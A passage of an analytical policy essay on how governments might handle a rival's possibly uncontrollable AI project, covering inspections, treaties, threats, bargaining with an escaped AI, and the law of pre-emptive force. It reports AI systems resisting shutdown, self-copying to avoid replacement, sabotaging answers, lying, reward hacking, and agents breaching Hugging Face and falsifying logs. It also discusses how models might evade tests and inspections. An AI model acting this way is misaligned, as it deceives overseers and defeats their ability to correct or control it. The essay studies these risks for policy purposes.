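Even a simple line of communication could prevent a war, though. Suppose Belmark's system escapes and starts attacking Arland's power grid. Arland would probably assume Belmark had ordered the attack. A message saying it was an accident would help only a little, since a hostile Belmark would send the same one. But if Belmark warned Arland before the damage appeared, and gave it the technical details needed to block the system, Arland would have good reason to believe the message, because a real attacker would not hand over the means of stopping it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban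 missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. If Arland and Belmark have no such line when the engineer defects, they will have to improvise one.

### What inspectors could check

Patell and Guest explain that outsiders would need to confirm that a country's known AI systems either lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them, and that the country has no other powerful systems. Both are hard to confirm, but some parts of the task are much easier than others.

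| What to check | How inspectors could check it | Where cheating could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, a count on site | Smuggled chips, or older ones that nobody tracked |
| Power | Meters, and satellite images of the cooling equipment | Small sites, or forbidden work that looks like customers' work |
| Large training runs | Records of the run, which inspectors repeat in part | A run that the developer splits into pieces or spreads over several sites |
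| What a model can do | Tests of the finished system | A model that behaves differently under test, or a weaker model in place of the real one |
| Copies of the weights | Interviews with staff, controls on network connections | A few storage drives in another building |

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep records of every large run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the computation to confirm that the records led to the snapshots. A snapshot that matched no declared run would reveal a secret run.

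Inspectors would only need to check a sample of chips. Suppose Belmark uses a tenth of its chips for forbidden work, and inspectors check 50 chips at random. The chance that they pick at least one of those chips is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. If Belmark cheats with only one chip in a hundred, the chance falls to about 40 percent, but six such visits would raise it to 95 percent. A large secret run on declared chips would therefore be very risky for Belmark. The calculation doesn't cover chips the inspectors don't know about, which is why Shavit's proposal also depends on tracking chips from the factory.

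Arland could not have such a system within weeks. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips with built-in mechanisms to enforce limits might take several years to develop. A complete stop is much easier to verify than a rule about permitted uses, because idle chips draw very little power. An inspector could read the electricity meter, and Arland could check by satellite that the cooling fans had stopped. If the site really does serve commercial customers, Belmark would have to move the customers' work elsewhere temporarily, and Arland could offer to pay for that.

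Even if Belmark stopped the facility and was honest about it, it could not prove that no copies of the weights exist elsewhere, so it could not fully reassure a minister who fears that they do. But a copy is less dangerous without many chips to run on, unless the AI is already capable enough to get chips for itself.

Belmark also has reasons to refuse inspections that are unrelated to a dangerous system. An inspector might steal the methods that make its models good, or report which walls are thickest. Inspectors from a neutral country or instruments that show only whether the site is within the agreed limits would reduce this fear. After Iran's experience, Belmark will also ask what Arland intends to do with a bad report.

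### Promises that must survive a change in power

Inspections could show Arland what Belmark is doing now, but a minister who fears domination wants to know what Belmark will do once it has the finished system. Patell and Guest study this problem from the leading country's side, asking how the United States could demonstrate restraint, meaning a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if its AI would let it do so easily. Belmark is in the same position in the invented case.

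They identify two obstacles. In the power-shift problem, a penalty that would hold Belmark to its word today may no longer deter it once AI has made it far stronger. In the type-shift problem, Belmark's intentions may change. Its present leaders may mean to leave Arland alone, but others may replace them, or the same leaders may want more once domination becomes possible.

A government usually makes a promise believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest take four kinds of cost from the literature on international relations.

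| Kind of signal | Who pays and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Belmark pays later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would embarrass its leaders if they broke it |
| Sunk cost | Belmark pays now, whatever it does later | Sending troops to a border in a crisis |
| Installment cost | Belmark pays later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory |
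| Reducible cost | Belmark pays now, but gets some of it back if it keeps its word | A deposit with a third country |

Costs that Belmark pays regardless of its later behaviour do not help it show Arland that it is peaceful. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 20 to a peaceful Belmark and 80 to an aggressive one, which could then go on to dominate Arland. Either would pay 15 for a gesture of goodwill, but only the aggressive one would pay 50, so a more expensive gesture should worry Arland more. Threats work the opposite way, because a government that pays to mobilise troops shows that it cares about the outcome.

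A penalty that Belmark suffers only if it breaks its word is more promising. Domination adds 60 to what the aggressive Belmark gains, so the penalty would have to exceed 60. Embarrassment is unlikely to be enough. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and a state that no longer needs other countries can ignore their complaints. A deposit worth 70, which Belmark would lose if it broke its word, would be enough today. But if AI makes Belmark's economy ten times larger, the deposit might matter to it only as much as 7 does now, and it would break its word and lose the money.

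Patell and Guest therefore suggest that Belmark keep many of its chips in a third country as a deposit and use them remotely. That country would seize or destroy the chips if Belmark attacked Arland. The chips should stay valuable for as long as AI is the source of Belmark's strength. Belmark would have to defeat Arland and recover the chips at the same time, which is harder than defeating Arland alone. In effect, Belmark would be agreeing to give the third country the power to sabotage it without a military strike. The arrangement still has large gaps, since Belmark would keep its weights and might have built enough chips at home by the time it attacked to do without the deposited ones.

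### Guarantees that close off the choice

Belmark could also try to make itself unable to dominate other countries, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build systems that lack certain abilities, such as designing new weapons or crippling another country's networks. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even if Belmark's own generals ask.

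Arland would have little left to fear from Belmark's ambitions if it could be confident of such a guarantee. However, users still find ways to get AI systems to do things their developers forbade, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training behind a refusal. A system that cannot design weapons may still speed up the chemistry and engineering that weapons depend on. The guarantee would also have to carry over from each system to the next one it helps build, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

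A guarantee that did pass from one generation to the next could itself be dangerous. Engineers would have to make the system resist changes to some of its goals, while people who worry about losing control want to be able to correct a system that goes wrong. The guarantee could therefore ease Arland's fear of domination but make a loss of control harder to reverse. A promise of restraint also doesn't address the danger that the engineer describes, because Belmark cannot usefully promise how it will use a system that it cannot control. Arland needs a promise about whether Belmark will finish the system.

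Patell and Guest also suggest more ordinary measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could insist on being consulted before the United States attacks anyone, although the requirement would be tricky to draft. One earlier bill counted a conflict as significant only if it involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-enabled weapons might not meet either condition.

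They think no single measure would be enough but several together might be, because a rival that already has doubts needs only some reassurance to keep it from fighting. This hope is reasonable, but it offers much less comfort to a cabinet that has already concluded that Belmark means to dominate it.

Private ownership complicates diplomacy, since a government may be making promises about a company's machines. Patell and Guest observe that rivals often ignore the distinction between a company and its government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its ability as an extension of American state power. Arland may likewise take a reckless remark by a Belmark company director as government policy.

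### Needing fewer promises

Arland can also make itself less dependent on Belmark's promises. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy, written for the United States, prepares for a rival's success by strengthening the country's own defences. If separate command networks and hardened power stations kept Arland's share in the earlier bargaining example at 45 percent, instead of letting it fall to 20, the two countries could stay at peace without any promise about the future. Arland would still need to trust its defences, which it could not test against a system that did not exist yet.

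Mazarr's alternative to deterrence by sabotage follows the same logic, since nobody gains much by striking first at a country that is hard to defeat. A stronger power grid does not frighten anyone, unlike a threat. It would also help against an escaped system that attacked Arland's networks, though probably not against one far more capable than the people defending them.

However, his advice to conceal data centers conflicts with diplomacy, because an agreement that relies on inspection cannot work if both sides hide their sites. Arland and Belmark could strengthen the buildings and still declare their locations.

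### A treaty with force in reserve

The most detailed plan for halting the race altogether is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the most dangerous kinds of AI development but lets people keep using many of today's models.

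The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4 in 2023. Members would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move the chips into monitored buildings. They would also ban research that could make superintelligence easier to reach or the treaty harder to verify.

The limit of 16 chips is strict because larger clusters could quickly reach the limit on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years at full speed to reach it. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take 12 days, and the data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the equivalent of 81,000, would take less than four hours. Real training runs are slower, perhaps by a factor of three, but that doesn't change the conclusion. Judging by Horinger's power use,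 1,000 chips would need only about 2 megawatts, which a satellite could easily miss. Inspectors would have to look for chips rather than buildings, and closely monitor how the largest sites use theirs.

The ban on research is probably the hardest part to enforce. A researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, and that method might greatly reduce the computation needed to build something dangerous. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a run at the legal limit would match one nine times larger today. MIRI's researchers concede that progress in AI could make their plan less effective. They also say that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that they still do not.

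If a country broke the rules, the members could take what the draft calls protective actions, starting with measures such as sanctions and escalating to cyber operations and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI facilities. The justification is that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger every member, so the plan resembles Yudkowsky's but is worked out in more detail.

Holding force in reserve would be most useful against a small country that tried to build a secret data center. The threat is much less convincing against the United States and China, which lead the coalition. If China caught the United States cheating, it would face the same choice between war and acceptance as it does under deterrence by sabotage, though it would have better evidence and other members might agree with it. The treaty would therefore depend mostly on Washington and Beijing both believing that superintelligence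 would kill them too. They would probably never sign without that belief, and as long as they held it they would seldom need to threaten each other.

Arland could still use parts of the draft even though Belmark has signed nothing. It could ask Belmark to accept the same limits that Arland accepts, and open Arland's own sites to the same inspectors. This would be a sacrifice for Arland, but if its cabinet refuses to make it, Belmark might reasonably suspect that Arland is using safety as a way to slow down a competitor.

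### When a threat helps

Some ministers will want to negotiate while keeping bombers ready to strike. They can point to Cuba in 1962 and North Korea in 1994, but in both cases Washington made concessions as well as threats.

Schelling explained why a threat must come with a promise. If Arland threatens to attack unless Belmark stops, Belmark must also believe that Arland won't attack if it does stop. Suppose Belmark would lose 30 by stopping and 100 in a strike, and it thinks the chance of a strike is 50 percent if it refuses and 10 percent if it complies. Its expected loss is then 50 if it refuses and 30 + 10 = 40 if it complies, so it complies.

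Now suppose that Arland moves more aircraft forward and its politicians start calling for the end of Belmark's government. Belmark now puts the chance of a strike at 90 percent if it refuses and 70 percent if it complies. Refusing costs 90 and complying costs 30 + 70 = 100, so the larger threat has made Belmark less willing to comply. In this example, Belmark will comply only if the gap between the two chances exceeds 30 percentage points. Arland can widen the gap by making its offer more believable as well as by making its threat more frightening.

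Publicity can also make a threat fail, because giving in to an open ultimatum could humiliate Belmark's leaders. With that humiliation, they might lose 50 by complying instead of 30. Even the milder threat would then fail, because they would still lose 50 by refusing but would now lose 60 by complying. A private demand is easier to accept, and Belmark could describe the halt to its public as routine maintenance, though Arland would then get no credit for it.

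The hardest problem with threatening an AI facility is that the AI can be moved before an attack. Khrushchev could not have hidden his missile sites overnight once the Americans had photographed them, but Belmark could copy its weights to another site as soon as it heard the threat. Arland would do better to ask for a short halt before it mentions force, while Belmark still sees little reason to hurry. But Arland's aircraft may already have given the threat away by the time it asks. Deterrence by sabotage argues instead that governments will accept inspection only under threat. This may be true of a government that wants to dominate its rivals, but Belmark might admit inspectors for its own sake if it feared what its company was building.

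### The case against talking

Belmark may negotiate only to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, makes a similar complaint about the 2026 summits between the United States and China, saying in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* that Beijing's aim was to drag things out and keep talking. If Belmark's system will be complete within weeks, talks alone might give it enough time to finish.

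Arland can answer this by asking for the halt first and discussing everything else afterwards. Iran and six powers did something similar in 2013, when Iran froze parts of its nuclear program while they negotiated the 2015 agreement. Once the chips are idle, Belmark gains much less from delay, and it has a reason to hurry if it wants its customers back.

Belmark's answer would also be evidence about whether the site is dangerous, though a refusal might be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose Belmark would refuse a halt 90 percent of the time if the site were dangerous and 40 percent of the time if it were harmless, since governments dislike taking orders from rivals. If Arland initially put the chance of danger at 30 percent, a refusal would raise it to 49 percent. Agreement would lower it to 7 percent, below the 10 percent at which a strike became better than doing nothing. Because agreement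 would be the stronger evidence, Arland has a good reason to make the offer easy to accept.

Critics also fear secret work, as happened in Iraq. Belmark might stop the chips at the site Arland is watching and carry on elsewhere. This is a serious weakness in any inspection, but force shares it, because Arland cannot bomb a site it does not know about. A halt would at least idle the largest known supply of chips without killing anyone. It would also keep Belmark's engineers within reach of foreign inspectors, who might hear about the other site.

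No court could force Belmark to keep an agreement either. Arland would have to rely on chip suppliers, who could stop selling to Belmark, and on the option of striking later, which would last only while the weights stayed in place. An agreement might therefore hold for a few years and then collapse, as those with North Korea and Iran did, but it might still gain more time than a strike on a leading AI project would.

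The strongest objection is the shortage of time. No government could draft, ratify and verify a treaty like MIRI's within weeks. But the leaders in the Cuban missile crisis agreed on terms within two weeks of Kennedy learning about the missiles, and halting work at one site is a simpler request than removing missiles from an island. Reaching terms would be far easier if the two governments already had a private line, people who knew each other, and a shared understanding of what an inspector may see. Governments can arrange this at little cost years before anyone defects.

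Preparation would not help if Belmark's leaders wanted the system badly, believed they could control it and thought Arland was bluffing, because they would have no reason to accept any terms Arland was likely to offer. Arland could still try to change their minds about the danger by sending the engineer's evidence and asking them to put her questions to their own staff. If they refused even to ask, Arland would be left with its defences, a strike that might come too late, or an approach to the system itself.

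## Peaceful contact with the AI system itself

Suppose the engineer's colleagues were right to worry. Belmark's system has stopped following its operators' instructions and has blocked their attempts to shut it down. Belmark's leaders admit this over a private line. Arland can still talk to them, but they cannot promise to halt something they don't control, so only the system itself might be able to agree to a halt.

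This case is hypothetical, since no AI system is known to have permanently escaped human control and none has negotiated with a government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The nearest real episode, though much smaller, became public in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI (2026), it had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some of their usual refusals reduced. The models got out onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying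 logs. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes the breach as a sign that models are getting better at long hacking operations, particularly without their safeguards.

Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intruder through ordinary security work, helped by their own AI tools, and OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on its side. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it. Nobody had to bargain with the models, because OpenAI still controlled the machines they ran on.

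Hugging Face announced the intrusion about a week before OpenAI said publicly whose models were responsible. A government that found a similar intruder in its power grid might not wait a week before blaming a rival. The incident channel between the United States and China could reduce that danger.

### Why a system might attack first

Writers on AI risk have mostly feared that a system would cause a catastrophe while carrying out a badly specified task. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they neglected the possibility that a system might see people as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them.

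Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, model this fear as a game in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). The AI in the game has goals people do not share, can anticipate what others will do, and is roughly as capable as a human. The law treats it as property. Its owner will want to switch it off or retrain it, because an AI with more suitable goals would be worth more. Almost any goal gives the AI a reason to resist, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. If it resists, the state will take the owner's side, so the AI has reason to see people in general as opponents.

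In the table below, the first number in each pair is what the AI gets and the second is what humans get. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

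The result depends on how much a surprise attack would gain. The two sides split 6,000 evenly if they live in peace. If a surprise attack gave the AI a 40 percent chance of taking all of it and otherwise left it with nothing, the attack would be worth 2,400 on average, less than the 3,000 it gets from peace. Such an AI would attack only if it expected humans to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other versions of the game are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

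Their model also shows why a threat would do little good. An AI that already expects people to destroy it has nothing more to lose when Arland threatens to bomb the building. Like Belmark's leaders, the AI will give in to a threat only if it believes that complying will make it safer.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to the same conflict and expects settlements to be harder to reach than between states. One reason is that the two sides are more likely to disagree about who would win. AI abilities are hard to measure, humans and AIs have never fought a war to serve as a guide, and many people may assume they would certainly win against a machine.

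Once fighting starts, it may also be hard to limit. Human enemies have often stopped at a coastline or spared cities because each side expected the other to recognize the same boundary. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side does better by showing restraint only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will too.

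### How trade could make peace worth more

Salib and Goldstein think a law against deleting or retraining an AI without good reason would be too fragile. Suppose the law softened what humans do to a peaceful AI, so that the AI got 1,500 and humans got 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting back. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law could work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so together they would need more than the 3,999 available. Humans would also give up something every day to protect the AI, so it would have reason to doubt that the protection would last.

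A peace treaty has a different weakness, which is that no court could punish a side that broke it by destroying the other. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose small contracts, which courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. It would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed it, rights that companies already have.

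In their example each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking, and trade can continue indefinitely. They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

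The argument works only if both sides expect a very long relationship. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance after each deal that trade will end for good, the deals are worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 on average, and attacking is better. For trade to be better, the chance has to stay below 0.06 percent. A new government in Belmark could end the trade, and so could an advance that left the AI with no need for human partners. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later gains less would generally just mean that more deals are needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of deals would make trade better than attacking.

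Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side still does better to attack if it expects the other to. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, for example, the AI should trade only when it is more than 50 percent sure that humans will too. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only 17 percent sure. Contract rights would therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that laws could help by making it clear to everyone what to expect.

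People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. But an AI short of energy would see people as competitors, since they need energy too, and might prefer to seize the power supply.

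Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that are strong enough to resist but weak enough to fear losing. Rendall and colleagues warn that an escaped superintelligence might put itself at the top of the international order, where it would have little reason to bargain. Contact is therefore most promising with systems weaker than a superintelligence, which are the ones Arland's ministers fear least.

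### Whether there is a party to deal with

A bargain is possible only if the AI has goals that last. Because training only rewards behaviour, a system may learn a goal its makers did not intend. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets for points. They also cite tests in which models sabotaged their own answers or tried to copy themselves elsewhere after being told that a system with different goals would replace them. Those models acted as if they had goals to protect, but researchers had designed the tests to see whether they would.

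The agents at Hugging Face seem to have wanted only the answers to a test. If Belmark's system also has no lasting goals, it would probably have no use for a treaty, and the case for bargaining with it fails. There would also be much less reason to expect a deliberate first strike, because the system would not plan a war to secure its future. It could still do great damage while pursuing a narrow task, so it would be worthwhile to ask what it is trying to do. It might want something that Arland could safely give it.

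The system might lie. Salib and Goldstein mention that GPT-4 pretended to be blind when testers had it hire a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. CICERO, an AI built to play the board game Diplomacy, formed alliances with human players and then broke them. Arland would learn little from a promise of peace by Belmark's system or by Belmark's leaders, because either could make the promise while planning an attack. Arland would learn more if the system revealed where all its copies were running, because a system planning an attack would want to hide them. But the system could reveal most of its copies and hide the rest.

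Because an AI can run as many copies, it is also unclear who is agreeing to a deal. Vox reports that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers at once. Salib and Goldstein think that copies with the same goals, if they can coordinate, are best understood as a single decision-maker, but they leave open how to tell one AI from another. Suppose that 700 copies accept Arland's terms and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking them. If those chances are independent, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one copy will break the deal. If the copies all reason alike, they will probably keep the deal or break it together. A breach would then be less likely, but far worse than a breach by one copy, which would be easier to contain, especially if the others helped.

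### Whether people could keep their side

The system would have as much reason to doubt Arland as Arland would have to doubt the system. A promise from Arland would not bind Belmark, whose law lets the company delete the system, or any other government that wanted the system destroyed. Arland's own parliament could repeal the promise after the danger had passed. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people will reliably honour rights that require them to give something up, citing the treatment of farm animals.

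These talks would also alarm Belmark. Arland's offer of computing time to Belmark's most powerful system would look much like an attempt to steal the system, and Belmark might attack to prevent that. Arland would be wise to involve Belmark from the start. If Belmark agreed, a third country could hold the chips that the two governments offered, so that neither government could take them back alone. Patell and Guest suggest this arrangement for promises between states.

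Some of the most important terms of a deal with the system would change the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch, which would weaken the system and leave it dependent on people's goodwill. If the system keeps the right to improve itself, people will soon be the weaker side. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because a limited right to improve still allows a limited shift in power. He also cites Fearon's argument that rational rivals may be able to adjust peacefully to gradual shifts. Small steps might therefore be acceptable to both sides, if people can measure the system's abilities well enough to know how large each step is.

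Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, and letting AIs take part in democratic politics. These would take years to put in place, so Arland would have to make do with a few small exchanges whose results it could check.

### What force could do after an escape

Bargaining looks less strange compared with the alternatives. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three responses to an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The United States might be able to carry out each one quickly, without other countries' help and with effects worldwide.

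| Response | Side effects | Vermeer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Massive damage to power grids and other vital systems, and possible nuclear retaliation by states that mistake it for a first strike | Very uncertain effect, and unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances |
| Shutting down the global internet | Severe disruption of essential services, including the communications that people would need to fight the AI | Formidable obstacles, and unlikely to work fully |
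| Releasing specialised AI tools to crowd out or delete the rogue AI | People might lose control of these tools too | Relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative |

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. Even if an internet shutdown contained the AI, people would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse might hurt people's ability to respond more than it hurt the AI. He wants governments to plan together before a crisis, and above all to prevent one.

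The study leaves out missile strikes on computing and power infrastructure because an initial look suggested that they would be hard to carry out on a global scale. Bombing Belmark's site might still help if the system were confined to it, a case the study does not cover. The study also leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, but describes them as "likely critical elements" of an overall strategy. That description is a reason to study contact, but it is not evidence that contact would work. The study is preliminary, and better tools could change its conclusions.

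### Whether talks would only give it time

While Arland talks, the system could copy itself, find more chips or prepare an attack. How much this matters depends on whether the system has already spread. The earlier calculation used invented losses, with the catastrophe counted as 100. Assume now that the danger is certain. If the system is still confined to one site, a strike with a 50 percent chance of averting the catastrophe leaves an expected loss of 55, including the risk of war, while talks with the AI with a 10 percent chance of working leave 90. If copies have already spread and a strike has only a 5 percent chance of working, the expected loss from striking rises to 100, while talks still leave 90.

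On these figures, contact is a poor choice while the system is confined but the better one after it has escaped. During confinement, Arland also has a better option than bombing, which is to help Belmark cut the site's power. Belmark's leaders may well accept help because they want the system stopped too, and a shutdown by the owner is far less likely than bombing to start a war. Contact during the attempt might still help if it kept the system from resisting, but Arland should not delay the shutdown for it.

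However, a government that negotiated only with systems it could not shut down would give every system a reason to escape. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms use similar reasoning. To reward cooperation, people should offer terms while the system is still under control, when they would probably also have to concede less.

### Paying a system to reveal its goals

Some AI safety researchers propose paying AI systems to disclose that they have goals their developers did not intend. Suppose a system thinks it has a 5 percent chance of seizing control, which it values at 5,000 units, and that it will end up with nothing if it fails. Trying is then worth 250 units to it, so a reliable offer of 300 should persuade it to confess. If it has already escaped and its chance has risen to 60 percent, the offer would have to exceed 3,000.

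If the system confessed, the developer would learn that its training had gone wrong in time to correct the next system. Belmark might find the confession more convincing than the fears of a few engineers. In return, the system could receive computing time, money for a cause of its choosing, or a promise not to delete its weights.

A system whose goals are exactly what its developer wanted might falsely confess to get the money, perhaps to give it to charity. If one system in ten had hidden goals, half of those confessed for payment, and 5 percent of the others falsely confessed, about 53 percent of confessions would be true. Silence would offer little reassurance, since about 5.5 percent of the silent systems would still have hidden goals. Developers could pay in full only for claims they can check, such as a claim that the system deliberately left a flaw in its own work.

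The system must also believe it will be paid. After a confession, its owner will first want to retrain or delete it, and Salib and Goldstein note that under present law the owner may break any promise made to the system. An independent trustee could hold the payment and the weights. Developers could also build a reputation by paying early systems for confessions, which would cost little, and publishing the results, which later systems might encounter in their training data. But if a system's goals turned out to be dangerous, the developer would have to choose the form of payment carefully, because computing time is useful for almost anything.

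Arland cannot make this offer itself, since the system belongs to Belmark and a foreign attempt to get its secrets would look like espionage. Arland could suggest the idea to Belmark and share the engineer's evidence, and it could make the same offer to the systems in its own data centers.

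## Law and ethics of striking first

So far, Arland's ministers have asked what a strike would achieve and risk. They also need to know whether they have a right to strike. International law has separate rules for when a state may use force and for what it may attack once fighting starts, so a strike can satisfy one set and violate the other. Philosophers disagree about whether these legal limits are the right ones.

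### The ban on force and the right of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. An ultimatum to Belmark could therefore break the law before any attack began, and so could the threat of bombing at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder.

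In *Attacking Big Data*, published on Articles of War, a West Point website about the law of war, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list the exceptions to the ban on using force on another state's territory. A state may use force there with that state's consent, with the authorisation of the UN Security Council, or in self-defence against an armed attack that is under way or imminent.

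Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers who think the right begins a little earlier usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show that its need to defend itself was "instant, overwhelming", with no other means available and no time to deliberate. The response also had to go no further than that need required.

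Most lawyers take Webster's words to mean that the attack must be imminent, that only force could stop it, and that the defender may do no more than is needed to stop it. This last condition, called proportionality, limits the scale of the whole response and differs from the proportionality rule that protects civilians during a war.

### How far before an attack the right begins

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions on when a state may use force in self-defence, according to Middle East Eye. The strictest allows force only after an attack has occurred. A more permissive one also allows it against an imminent attack. The loosest allows it against future threats, especially those a government thinks endanger its existence. Milanovic says most international lawyers consider this last position untenable. The International Court of Justice has never formally ruled on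 self-defence before an attack, as the Law Gazette notes. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, though Israel had called it anticipatory self-defence.

In September 2002, the Bush administration argued in its national security strategy that the United States should "adapt the concept of imminent threat." The chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* said that lawyers had tied imminence to visible preparations, such as armies gathering at a border, but that terrorists and "rogue states" could hide their weapons and strike without warning. It held that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting early, even when nobody knows where or when the attack will come. Brookings (2002) pointed out that this stretched the accepted idea of preemption to cover preventive war.

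Part of this argument applies to data centers, because a developer can finish a training run without massing troops. But few governments accepted the change. In 2004 a panel of former statesmen and officials, appointed by the UN secretary-general, agreed that a state may act against an imminent attack. It said that a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should take that evidence to the Security Council.

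Michael Schmitt, an American authority on the law of war, has proposed a test that does not depend on how soon an attack will come. Under the test, which he sets out in Articles of War's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), a state may strike first if its enemy has irrevocably decided to attack and has the capability to do so, and the state will soon be unable to defend itself effectively. Lawyers call this the "last window of opportunity" test. Schmitt thinks it would be absurd to make a state absorb a first blow it could have prevented. Nicholas Tsagourias, who teaches law at Sheffield, agrees in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). He would let governments weigh the probability and likely scale of an attack, and whether they will have another chance to stop it with less harm.

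Critics reply that this is not the law. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts four states that have claimed such a right: the United States, Britain, Australia and, by its conduct, Israel. The 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement have repeatedly rejected any expansion of Article 51. Customary law depends on what states in general do and accept as law, so four supporters are far too few to establish the right.

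The same essay shows how the test became looser in practice. In 2022 Schmitt rejected Russia's justification for invading Ukraine because Ukraine had not decided to attack, and he listed the capability to attack among the conditions for a lawful first strike. In 2025 nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon, but Schmitt thought it reasonable to take into account the likelihood that Iran would soon get one. Opinio Juris asks whether "near-term" means a week or a year, and how likely the weapon must be. Schmitt called the Iranian case hard and thought reasonable lawyers could disagree about it.

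Thomas Oakley, a retired US Army lawyer, argues in Articles of War's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) that Webster was mainly concerned with necessity, and that imminence is only one sign of it. On this reading, a state must face an armed attack or "measures tantamount to one", alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable, and competent intelligence must show that action is needed now. He thinks this can cover an enemy that is about to reach "strategic immunity", where the consequences of attacking it would be too severe. Any AI project that disperses its chips or moves underground would bring its owner closer to that point, even if the owner did so only for fear of being bombed.

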